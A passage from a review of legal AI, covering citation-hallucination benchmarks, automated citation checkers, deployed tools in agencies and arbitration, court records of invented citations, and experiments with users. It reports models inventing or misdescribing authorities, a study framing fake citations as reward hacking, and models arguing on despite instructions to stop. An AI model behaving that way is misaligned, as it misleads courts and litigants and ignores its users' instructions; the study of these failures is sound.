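These results do not mean that 94% of the citations were invented, because a model that named a real and relevant precedent got no credit if the court had cited a different one. The 400-token limit on answers also left little room for a long list of authorities. The low scores show that models cannot reliably reconstruct a court's citations from memory, and the misleading answer rate shows that their answers seldom disclose this.

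Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured more directly how often models invent citations. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a subscription service. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025.

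Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. Checking therefore takes more work even if the error rate stays the same. The test did not count it as an error when a model cited a real case for a point the case doesn't support, so the true error rates are probably higher.

AI models cite sources partly because of how they are trained. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared versions of the open model OLMo 2. The version trained only to continue text included a citation in 5.3% of its outputs, while the version trained to follow instructions did so in 76%.

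### Error rates that depend on the database

An automated audit looks up each citation in a reference database, so gaps in the database can look like mistakes by the model. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. Four commercial models each answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and software checked every statute article they cited against a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions. Ovcharov then checked the same 400 answers against a much larger version of the database.

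| | Smaller database | Larger database |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records | about 467,000 | 331 million |
| Citations apparently hallucinated | 15% to 21% | 0.1% to 1.1% |
| Model with the best score | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Nova Pro |

Rarely cited articles are the first to go missing from a small database. If it contains a random fraction *p* of all citation records, an article with *k* records has this chance of appearing in it:

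```
P(article is in the database) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With *p* at 0.0015, roughly the ratio between the two databases, an article cited 1,000 times has a 78% chance of appearing in the smaller one, and an article cited 100 times has a 14% chance. This model reproduced the scores from the smaller database to within 0.018 on average, though it uses no information about the language models. In one answer from a fifth system, six consecutive articles of the Customs Code on liability for customs offences all counted as hallucinations because the smaller database had none of them.

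Ovcharov also compared the flagged citations with a separate register of legislation. All 54 articles that the smaller database had flagged in the fifth system's answers were real. The larger database flagged only four articles in the other models' answers. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no court in the database had cited, and the fourth may have been repealed. Even with the larger database, the differences between the four models were too small to rank them using 100 questions.

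A low rate on this test shows only that a model rarely invents articles. The software did not check whether an article supported the answer, so a model could score perfectly by citing real but irrelevant law. Separating citations known to be false from those that nobody can find is a sensible precaution. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* does this for US cases, recording a legal citation as "unverifiable" if CourtListener has no match.

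### Software that checks citations

Software could do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues collected excerpts from real appeal briefs and inserted five kinds of error: nonexistent cases, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They added existing examples of language models' descriptions of holdings, for a total of 1,300 excerpts. The software checkers could search CourtListener and the web.

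GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers.

Some of these failures came from the databases. About a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The test also included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, while GPT-5 often found the case elsewhere and flagged 25%. CourtListener has no information on whether a precedent is still good law, so a litigant without a paid subscription may be unable to complete the third check.

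*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gave models the text of the cited source, so they did not have to find it themselves. Verma altered real citations by substituting an unrelated case, another case from the same document, or a different page of the right case. The table shows the results for court opinions as percentages.

| Model | Unrelated case caught | Case from same document caught | Wrong page caught | Correct citations wrongly flagged |
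|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 |

Models often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the same subject. Telling them to check whether the page itself supported the claim raised the share of wrong pages caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also produced more false alarms. Some of the misses may not be real errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. In a small check, legal analysts agreed with 88% of the labels for these opinions.

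False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a brief contains 100 citations and five point to the wrong page. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would catch three of the five and wrongly flag about 12 of the other 95. A lawyer would have to look up about 15 citations to find three errors, and would miss the other two. When time is short, this is still better than checking all 100, as long as nobody treats an unflagged citation as verified.

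### Teaching models to abstain

A model could avoid many bad citations by admitting that it has found no suitable authority, but simply asking it to do so helps only a little. When Chen and colleagues told models to express uncertainty, the models presented fewer invented authorities with confidence but did not name more correct ones. Refusing to answer at all is not a solution either because, as Taranukhin and Shwartz point out, it withholds information that the law clearly supports, such as the ordinary appeal deadline and its exception.

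*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models notice when the right authority is missing. Each of 5,314 questions contained a passage from a US court opinion, with a blank where the judge had summarised the holding of a cited case. The model had to choose the missing holding from five options or answer "none of these". In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the correct answer.

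Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions with no right option. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious decision model, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of those questions. But it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the questions that did have a right option, compared with less than 8% for each text-generating model. All the text-generating models were relatively cheap, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at a low setting, so stronger models might do better.

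Demir accepted the best text-generating model's answer only if a decision model agreed, and sent the other questions to a person for review. This halved the number of wrong citations. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many unnecessary reviews a lawyer would accept to avoid one wrong citation, and Demir knows of no estimate of that number for legal research.

The same problem occurs when models write arguments. Demir cites research in which most models produced a legal argument despite instructions to stop if the facts gave no basis for one. Such an argument may rely on facts that are not in the case, and checking only the cited precedent would not reveal this.

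Developers can also train models to prefer grounded answers, often with a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They paired each question with ten passages, either including the one that supported the answer or leaving it out, and had four models respond. Another model then labelled the responses. The preferred response was the one that best used the supporting passage, or an abstention if that passage was missing.

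Training the reward model on such pairs, together with general-purpose ones, raised its accuracy at choosing the better response in test pairs by up to 25.6 percentage points. Models trained mainly on Victorian criminal law also improved by 16.2 points on questions about US housing statutes, which suggests that what they learned applies beyond one body of law. The training data needed careful balancing, because differences in length can teach a model to favour short answers instead of grounded ones.

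Training tasks of this kind can be too easy. Ovcharov trained a small model to prefer real statute citations to corrupted ones, and it chose correctly 99.7% of the time. But the two texts in each pair came from the same template and differed only in the citation, and some of the fake articles had numbers above 9,000. Franzone and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using responses that models had written. But they measured how well the reward model judges answers, and a research tool trained with it might improve less.

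## Records of use in courts, agencies and arbitration

Some government agencies and at least one large arbitration body already use AI on real cases. They have described what their tools display and who makes the final decision, but have published very little about how often the tools are wrong. More is publicly known about what happens when people file AI output in court without checking it, because judges around the world have described more than 2,000 such cases.

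| Tool | What the user sees | Who signs the decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight (US Social Security Administration) | Facts from a disability decision, warnings about possible errors, and links to the relevant policies | A judge or appeals officer | Nationwide since 2018, and still in the agency's AI inventory in January 2024 |
| AI Appeals Assistant (Nevada) | A summary of an unemployment appeal and a draft ruling based on statutes and precedents | An appeals referee | The agency began the rollout in 2026 |
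| AI Arbitrator (American Arbitration Association) | Summaries of the claims, exhibits and law, an analysis of each key issue, and a draft award that cites the record | A human arbitrator | Available since November 2025, with no award issued by March 2026 |

### Checking disability decisions

People refused disability benefits by the Social Security Administration can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the agency's appeals office. Insight, a software tool, scans the text of the judge's decision and flags possible errors. Hearing offices run it on drafts before the judge issues them. Analysts at the appeals office use it when recommending whether to uphold a decision, change it or send it back. Insight doesn't recommend who should win, so it supports only part of the decision.

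*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, describes what Insight displays. A summary lists facts such as the claimant's date of birth and the date the disability allegedly began, and each warning links to the relevant policy. An analyst can therefore verify a warning easily, for example by comparing how the judge decided whether an impairment was severe with the guidelines on severity. But Insight mainly checks for contradictions and breaches of policy, so it could miss a judge's misreading of a medical report if the decision is consistent.

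The appeals office compared analysts who used Insight with those who didn't, across about 50,000 cases. Users recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for non-users. Adjudicators returned 12.6% of users' cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases, and users took 4.7 fewer days per case. These results are encouraging and unusually detailed for a deployed tool. However, analysts chose whether to use Insight, so part of the difference may come from more careful analysts choosing it.

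In a second study, more than 86% of Insight's warnings about the two types of error examined were correct. The audit doesn't give the number of errors Insight missed, but one employee told the auditors about a decision with a few legal errors that Insight had not flagged.

The auditors also surveyed staff. Of the 274 who had used Insight, 80% considered its warnings accurate and 74% found them useful. In the appeals office, 75 of 204 users said it made them faster and 15 said it made them slower. In the hearing offices, the figures were 7 and 16 of 70 users. One user explained that most of the feedback came after the decision was complete, so fixing a problem meant rewriting part of it.

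The agency expected Insight to reduce the number of decisions the appeals office sends back, but it didn't track whether this happened. At the time of the audit, Insight was mandatory at hearing offices only for decisions entirely in the claimant's favour, so the requirement didn't cover refusals, which are the decisions claimants appeal.

More recent results are hard to find. US Senators Wyden and Crapo wrote to the Social Security Administration to ask which metrics it uses to judge its AI tools. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", and its public page, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, links to a strategy and an inventory but gives no performance figures.

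Another of its tools, IMAGEN, converts the clinical text in applicants' health records into data so that adjudicators can find relevant appointments, reports and lab results more easily, according to ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*. The federal Technology Modernization Fund is spending $1.98 million to improve IMAGEN and the agency's case-processing system. The fund's project page, *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, lists expected benefits such as shorter processing times, but no measured ones. The most important figure would be how often IMAGEN fails to bring up a relevant record, because an adjudicator may not notice that anything is missing.

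### Drafting unemployment rulings in Nevada

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The state's employment agency worked with Google on a tool that drafts this ruling. Software transcribes the video hearing, and the AI compares the transcript with relevant cases and state and federal law. It then recommends a decision, and the referee verifies the findings and the sections of law, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). If the referee disagrees, they revise the draft, and the agency investigates what went wrong (TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive unemployment benefits*).

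When the agency tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents, according to The Nevada Independent's March 2026 article *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The agency's director said both problems had been fixed. A referee can catch a wrong statute by looking it up, but may have to read the whole file to notice that the tool has overlooked a document.

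The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct in nine out of ten cases, as judged by state workers, and the agency wants to do somewhat better. At 90% accuracy, referees would have to catch and correct 100 wrong decisions in every 1,000 appeals. The agency has not published the tool's actual accuracy or how often referees change its drafts.

The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation reported in an award application, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that its AI tool had cut the time to a decision by "up to 75%". Six months later, the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and preparing to use it on new ones, so the figure can't describe routine use. Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several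 hours. The tool could therefore save a lot of time on complicated appeals but might slow down the simplest ones.

Claimants have no say in whether the agency uses AI on their appeal. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, complains that they might not even know. A claimant who doesn't know that AI drafted the ruling has less reason to look for the kinds of mistakes AI makes.

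### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association provides arbitrators who settle disputes outside the courts. In November 2025, it opened its AI arbitrator to construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties have to agree to use it. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and on examples that experts had labelled. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains the process:

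1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries.
2. The AI produces an overview of the case, with a timeline and the key issues. The parties can comment on it.
3. The AI analyses each key issue for the human arbitrator, who can give it feedback.
4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, makes any changes and issues the final version.

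According to *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the AI's draft award cites the record, so the human arbitrator can check its statements against the evidence. The parties never see the draft or the analyses of the key issues. For example, a builder could correct a summary with the wrong invoice date, but if the AI then applied the wrong clause of the contract, only the human arbitrator could catch the mistake before the award became final.

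The association describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysing and summarising. According to *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026), an article in the Irish Law Society's Gazette, the association's chief technology officer gave the AI a larger role, saying the idea is to "let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output.

According to the association, the tool settles disputes 20% to 25% faster and costs 35% to 45% less. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the time falls from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, which would be a cut of 40% to 50%. The tool had not produced any awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so none of these figures can come from a substantial record of completed cases. The association gives no figures on accuracy or on how often arbitrators change the draft.

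Courts have already had to consider how much of an arbitrator's work AI may do. In the US case *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party asked whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI is outsourcing his role. In 2026 a court in Quebec annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance without an obvious sign, such as a citation to an invented case. A signed award can look the same whether the arbitrator worked through the evidence or simply accepted an AI draft, so its reasons may not reliably show how the arbitrator reached the decision.

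### Plans for judges in Britain and Germany

Courts in other countries are preparing similar tools. The British government announced in 2026 that AI assistants would help Crown Court judges with "research and case analysis", and IBM is working with regional courts in Germany on systems that include judgment drafting. These announcements don't include details of what a judge would see or figures on how well the tools work.

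Suttle and David Lillis tested one risk of using AI in this way. They had four language models write arguments for each side of appeals on which real judges had disagreed, and other models acted as judge. They randomly assigned the models to sides and repeated the procedure 24,000 times. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to more than 90% of contests, depending on the judging model.

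These were close cases, and nobody knows whether human judges are easier or harder to persuade. But a judge reading an AI analysis would see facts and legal authorities, with no sign that one side's better advocacy had influenced the conclusion. The analysis could be unfaithful in this way even if its citations were accurate.

### Invented citations in court

The main public record of AI errors in court is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough for a case to be included, though Charlotin lists some cases in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. The number of listed cases rose quickly during 2026.

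| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| Early July 2026 | 1,598 | Suttle |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill, a legal software company |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | *ABA Journal* |

Vaquill notes that 1,492 of the October cases, about two thirds, came from the United States. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most cases worldwide involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve lawyers. The pattern is similar in a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee (2026) attributes 64% of its entries to people or companies representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear.

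The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), shows how a check can fail. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing side questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies, but ChatGPT had written those too. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. A search for the decisions in an independent database would have exposed the problem.

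In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 Delaware case, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, so the brief still misstated the law.

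Experienced and well-resourced lawyers also make such mistakes. Wang and Gilpin cite a Reuters report from April 2026 that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading US law firm, had apologised for AI hallucinations in a court filing. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. According to the Guardian, quoted in a blog post (guestposter, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, 2026), the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Some users may therefore rely on AI without meaning to.

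In 2025, US federal judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi each withdrew an order that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI, and that both offices had issued the orders without completing their usual review of drafts.

### What the count leaves out

The number of new cases appears to be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the latest figures will probably rise as he finds more cases. His database grew by about 740 cases between early July and late November, while the third and fourth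 quarters account for only 493, so many of the additions were probably older cases.

Even a complete count of these decisions would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. A rise in cases could mean more errors, more use of AI or more careful judges. A mistake is also counted only if someone notices it and a judge mentions it in a decision that Charlotin can find. He says his US coverage is especially good because court records are easier to obtain there. Lee warns that his own figures can't show whether lawyers make fewer mistakes than people representing themselves.

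The record also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Suppose, for illustration, that courts notice half of all invented cases but only one in 20 misdescribed ones. If a database listed 90 invented cases and 10 misdescribed ones, the actual totals would be 180 and 200, so misdescribed cases would be more common. Hicks describes other failures that are even less likely to appear in such a database. In tests of AI-written briefs, the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings, which can harm the client even if every citation is correct.

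The database also omits errors that people catch beforehand, such as an invented case that a lawyer deletes before filing or a mistake that a referee corrects in a draft ruling. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, "all things considered", whereas Lee still considers them a significant problem. The count can't settle this disagreement. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings could help, because the sample would include accurate filings as well as errors that courts had missed.

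## Experiments on whether explanations help users catch errors

Court records show only the AI errors that somebody noticed. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can see what people do when the AI is wrong. Several groups have run experiments with law students, and one has run a trial with more than 1,500 sitting judges. These studies test whether AI output helps its users, not whether an explanation reflects what produced the answer.

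### Why right and wrong answers need separate scores

Suppose an AI tool answers a yes-or-no question in 100 cases and gets 80 right. Users either accept each answer or reject it and give the opposite one. The table compares three invented situations.

| | No explanations | Explanations that persuade | Explanations that expose errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
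| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 68 | 84 |

The persuasive explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 62 to 68, but users can't tell right answers from wrong ones any better than before. They accept more right answers, but also two more wrong ones. If they had accepted every answer without reading it, they would have made 80 correct decisions.

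The general formula shows why this happens. Here *q* is the share of answers the AI gets right, and *a* is the share of answers, right or wrong, that users accept.

```
correct decisions = q × a(right) + (1 − q) × (1 − a(wrong))
```

If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by the same amount *d*, the share of correct decisions changes by (2*q* − 1) × *d*. This change is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so almost any persuasive text will then seem to help. The difference between the two acceptance rates is a better sign of whether users can spot errors. That difference is zero in the first two columns and 50 percentage points in the third.

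Users also have to be more selective about which answers they reject as AI improves. If a tool is right in 98 of 100 cases, and users reject half of its wrong answers but also 5% of its right ones, they will make about 94 correct decisions, compared with 98 if they accepted every answer.

### What people can do without AI

Users can sometimes recognise a wrong answer from their own knowledge, but on some legal questions their knowledge is not much help. *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) reports an experiment in which 41 students predicted the European Court of Human Rights' fair-trial rulings from the facts alone. They were right 51% of the time. The court had found a violation in about 60% of the cases they read, so they would have done better by always answering "violation".

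Legal training made no significant difference to accuracy. Computer science students scored 49%, law students who had not studied human rights law scored 53%, and those who had studied it or worked on these cases before scored 48%. The students' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. About half of the students also received a model of the law that set out how the legal factors lead to a verdict. These students completed more cases but were almost exactly as accurate as the others (51.4% against 50.9%).

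No experienced human rights lawyers took part, and they might do better. Still, the result suggests that many users could not reject a wrong prediction in such a case just by reading the facts. An explanation would have to give them something else to check, such as the precedents the Court usually follows.

People do much better when the answer is somewhere in the file. In the Stanford experiment on default judgments, law students working without AI were right 78% to 96% of the time, depending on the requirement. Their main difficulty was finding the relevant page.

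### Highlighted passages and summaries

*Scalable and explainable legal prediction* reports a 61-person test of highlighting, which is one way to help users find the right page. The highlights, based on attention weights, did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of decisions.

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with a different task. In the study, 206 law students read legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, to identify certain text and judge the quality of the complaint. Some students saw AI highlighting, some a one-sentence AI summary, some both and some neither. Highlighting reduced students' time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference, and students who had both saved less time than those who had only the highlighting.

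Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Norkute and others that used highlights as explanations. Two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints. When the software highlighted the source text according to the model's attention weights, the average check took 83 seconds instead of 148. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time.

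The employees said the attention highlights made them trust the summaries more. More trust is not necessarily good, because people who trust a summary may check it less carefully. A shorter checking time could mean that they found the errors faster or that they stopped looking for them.

Highlighting may mainly help people find text, which would explain these results. It could speed up a search through a complaint, but it would do little for someone who has found the relevant passage and doesn't know what to conclude from it.

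### An assistant that quotes the court file

The Default Assistant both recommends an answer and shows users where to check it. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues first audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment without the tool. In 37, the court should have required the plaintiff to correct the paperwork first. In four, it should have reduced the amount, and in another four it should not have granted judgment at all, for example because the time limit for suing had passed.

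The assistant splits most requirements into smaller questions. If any answer is unfavourable, it marks the whole requirement "Not Satisfied". A user can click any quote beside a recommendation to open the original page.

The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who first had 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney. Each student then had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases. One group, chosen at random, saw the assistant's recommendations and quotes, while the other had only the checklist and the files. Each group completed 217 case reviews. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions and the time the assistant saved.

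| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78 | 86 | 88 | 33% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 94 | 94 | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 86 | 89 | 91 | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 87 | 92 | 92 | 19% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 | 7% |
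| Sworn declaration | 96 | 98 | 99 | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90 | 93 | 90 | 23% |

On average, students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The first two rows show the clearest gains in accuracy. For both, users have to find a particular date or amount in a long file, and they can check it quickly once they know where it is.

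The accuracy figure in the last row is unchanged, but students made different errors with the assistant. In 19 of the reviews, the plaintiff had asked for more than the complaint allowed. Students working alone caught 11 of these, and students with the assistant caught 18. But assisted students also wrongly rejected more valid requests, about 20 instead of 14, so the total number of errors was nearly the same. Missing an excessive request can leave a debtor owing too much, while wrongly rejecting a valid one may only mean that the creditor has to file again.

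For two other requirements, assisted students missed slightly more defects than students working alone. They caught 16 of 24 defects in the debtor's address and 13 of 17 in the balance, while students working alone caught 18 and 14. These differences are too small to show that the assistant misled anyone.

It is less clear how much the students contributed to the assisted results. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were wrong 11.7% of the time, the assistant alone 7.4%, and students with the assistant 6.9%. Most of the improvement could have come from accepting a fairly accurate tool's recommendations. The students may have corrected a few of its mistakes and accepted the rest, or corrected many but also replaced some right answers with wrong ones. Worledge and colleagues do not separately report how students responded to wrong recommendations.

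The experiment also had no group that saw recommendations without quotes, so it shows that the assistant as a whole helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the explanations.

Court staff may gain more or less than the students did, because they know the work better but have much less time per case. The students also seem to have been stricter than the court. In another 100 cases the researchers examined, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had major defects. Staff who use the assistant every day for months may also start accepting its answers without opening the quotes. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court before any permanent use.

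They also tested whether defendants' names had a hidden influence on the assistant. When they substituted names associated with different races and genders, the assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the groups. This makes bias based on names unlikely, but an address or a pattern of payments could still affect the answers.

### Writing with AI and checking its sources

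Four University of Minnesota law professors ran a trial with about 100 law students that covered several stages of legal work. The students received five sources on an unfamiliar subject: restrictions that stay attached to personal property when someone else acquires it. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, they had four tasks:

1. Combine the sources into a summary of the legal rule, in up to 75 minutes. Only one group could use AI.
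2. Answer six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Apply the rule to a client's problem in a memo, in up to 60 minutes and without AI.
4. Revise the memo in 20 minutes, with AI for everyone.

The students used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, explains that students uploaded the sources, had the model draft the rule, and were told to check it against the originals. This is close to how a lawyer should use a research tool that cites its sources.

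Students who used AI at the start wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and they also did better on the later memo without AI. The professors had expected them to do worse once they lost it. Schwarcz attributes the better memos to the better summaries. When the researchers adjusted for summary quality, the advantage on the memo disappeared, which suggests that the AI had helped students understand the rule.

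The revision stage went less well. Weak memos often improved when students revised them with AI, but some strong ones got worse. Schwarcz speculates that tired students accepted changes that blurred their meaning. Chance may also be part of the reason, because someone who writes an unusually good memo is likely to do less well the next time. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

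The trial shows that AI combined with the original sources can help people learn the law, but not how often they would notice if the AI misstated a source. An earlier trial by Schwarcz and others gives a little more evidence on errors. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that law students who used Vincent AI, a tool that searches legal sources, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, produced more. This suggests that Vincent AI made fewer errors or that its errors were easier to catch, which is a different benefit.

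### A trial with sitting judges

The largest trial took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) worked with the judiciary on JudgeGPT, a retrieval-augmented chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani court decisions and statutes and cites the passages it finds in footnotes that the judge can open.

In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, including how to check citations against the original sources. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course.

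Training greatly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT. Trained judges sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges who had access but took only the general course. Districts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median share of trained judges, about 20%, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The rate of appeals did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

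Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model chose the later opinion as better about 59% of the time for trained judges, compared with 42% in the group without JudgeGPT. On a sample of these comparisons, the model's choices matched those of two Pakistani lawyers 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

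These results are good for a working court system, but they don't show that judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes. Appeals are a poor measure of legal errors because a losing party may not notice an error or may lack the money to appeal. The study also counted only appeals within the trial courts, and the researchers don't yet know how many decisions higher courts will reverse. The platform recorded logins and conversations, but these records don't show whether a judge opened a footnote and compared it with the answer.

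*Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that about a fifth of judges' prompts asked the AI to do substantial parts of their work, such as suggesting the best decision. Training reduced the share of inappropriate requests. It also moved judges away from open-ended legal questions and towards tasks such as improving their own text, where they can easily compare the result with what they meant. In this trial, teaching judges what to ask may have prevented more errors than teaching them to check the answers, though the researchers did not measure either effect directly.

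Nielsen and colleagues review two randomised trials of a much simpler aid. American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial received scores estimating the risks. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the scores had little effect on decisions. In Polk County, Iowa, judges made more lenient decisions and also more harsh ones, without a matching change in reoffending. A score gives a judge very little to verify, so these trials can't show what a good explanation would do.

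### Advice before or after a person's own judgment

Courts can also choose when users see the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three fictional defendants from witness statements. Few of the participants had any legal background. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, without giving a reason. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

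One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first got it right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the rating.

But this advantage mostly disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change it. Then 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group agreed with the wrong rating (25 of the 150 participants in total), but it left another 67 unsure enough to choose "medium", which counted as wrong because the testimony pointed clearly one way.

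A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, found the same pattern. When the AI's ratings were wrong, people who judged first made better initial judgments but lost that advantage after seeing the ratings. The order made no significant difference in this larger experiment when the AI was right.

A court could therefore ask users to record their own view before seeing the AI's, but this alone would not protect the final decision. Agudo and colleagues suggest having a third person resolve any disagreement between the human and the AI. This would be expensive in a busy court, but it would preserve the user's original judgment for someone to examine.

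Lay people judging invented cases may also behave differently from officials. Agudo and colleagues cite research on RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the people it rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

### Showing evidence or writing persuasively

None of these legal experiments compared explanations that show evidence with explanations that are only well argued. Two experiments outside law give some idea of the difference.

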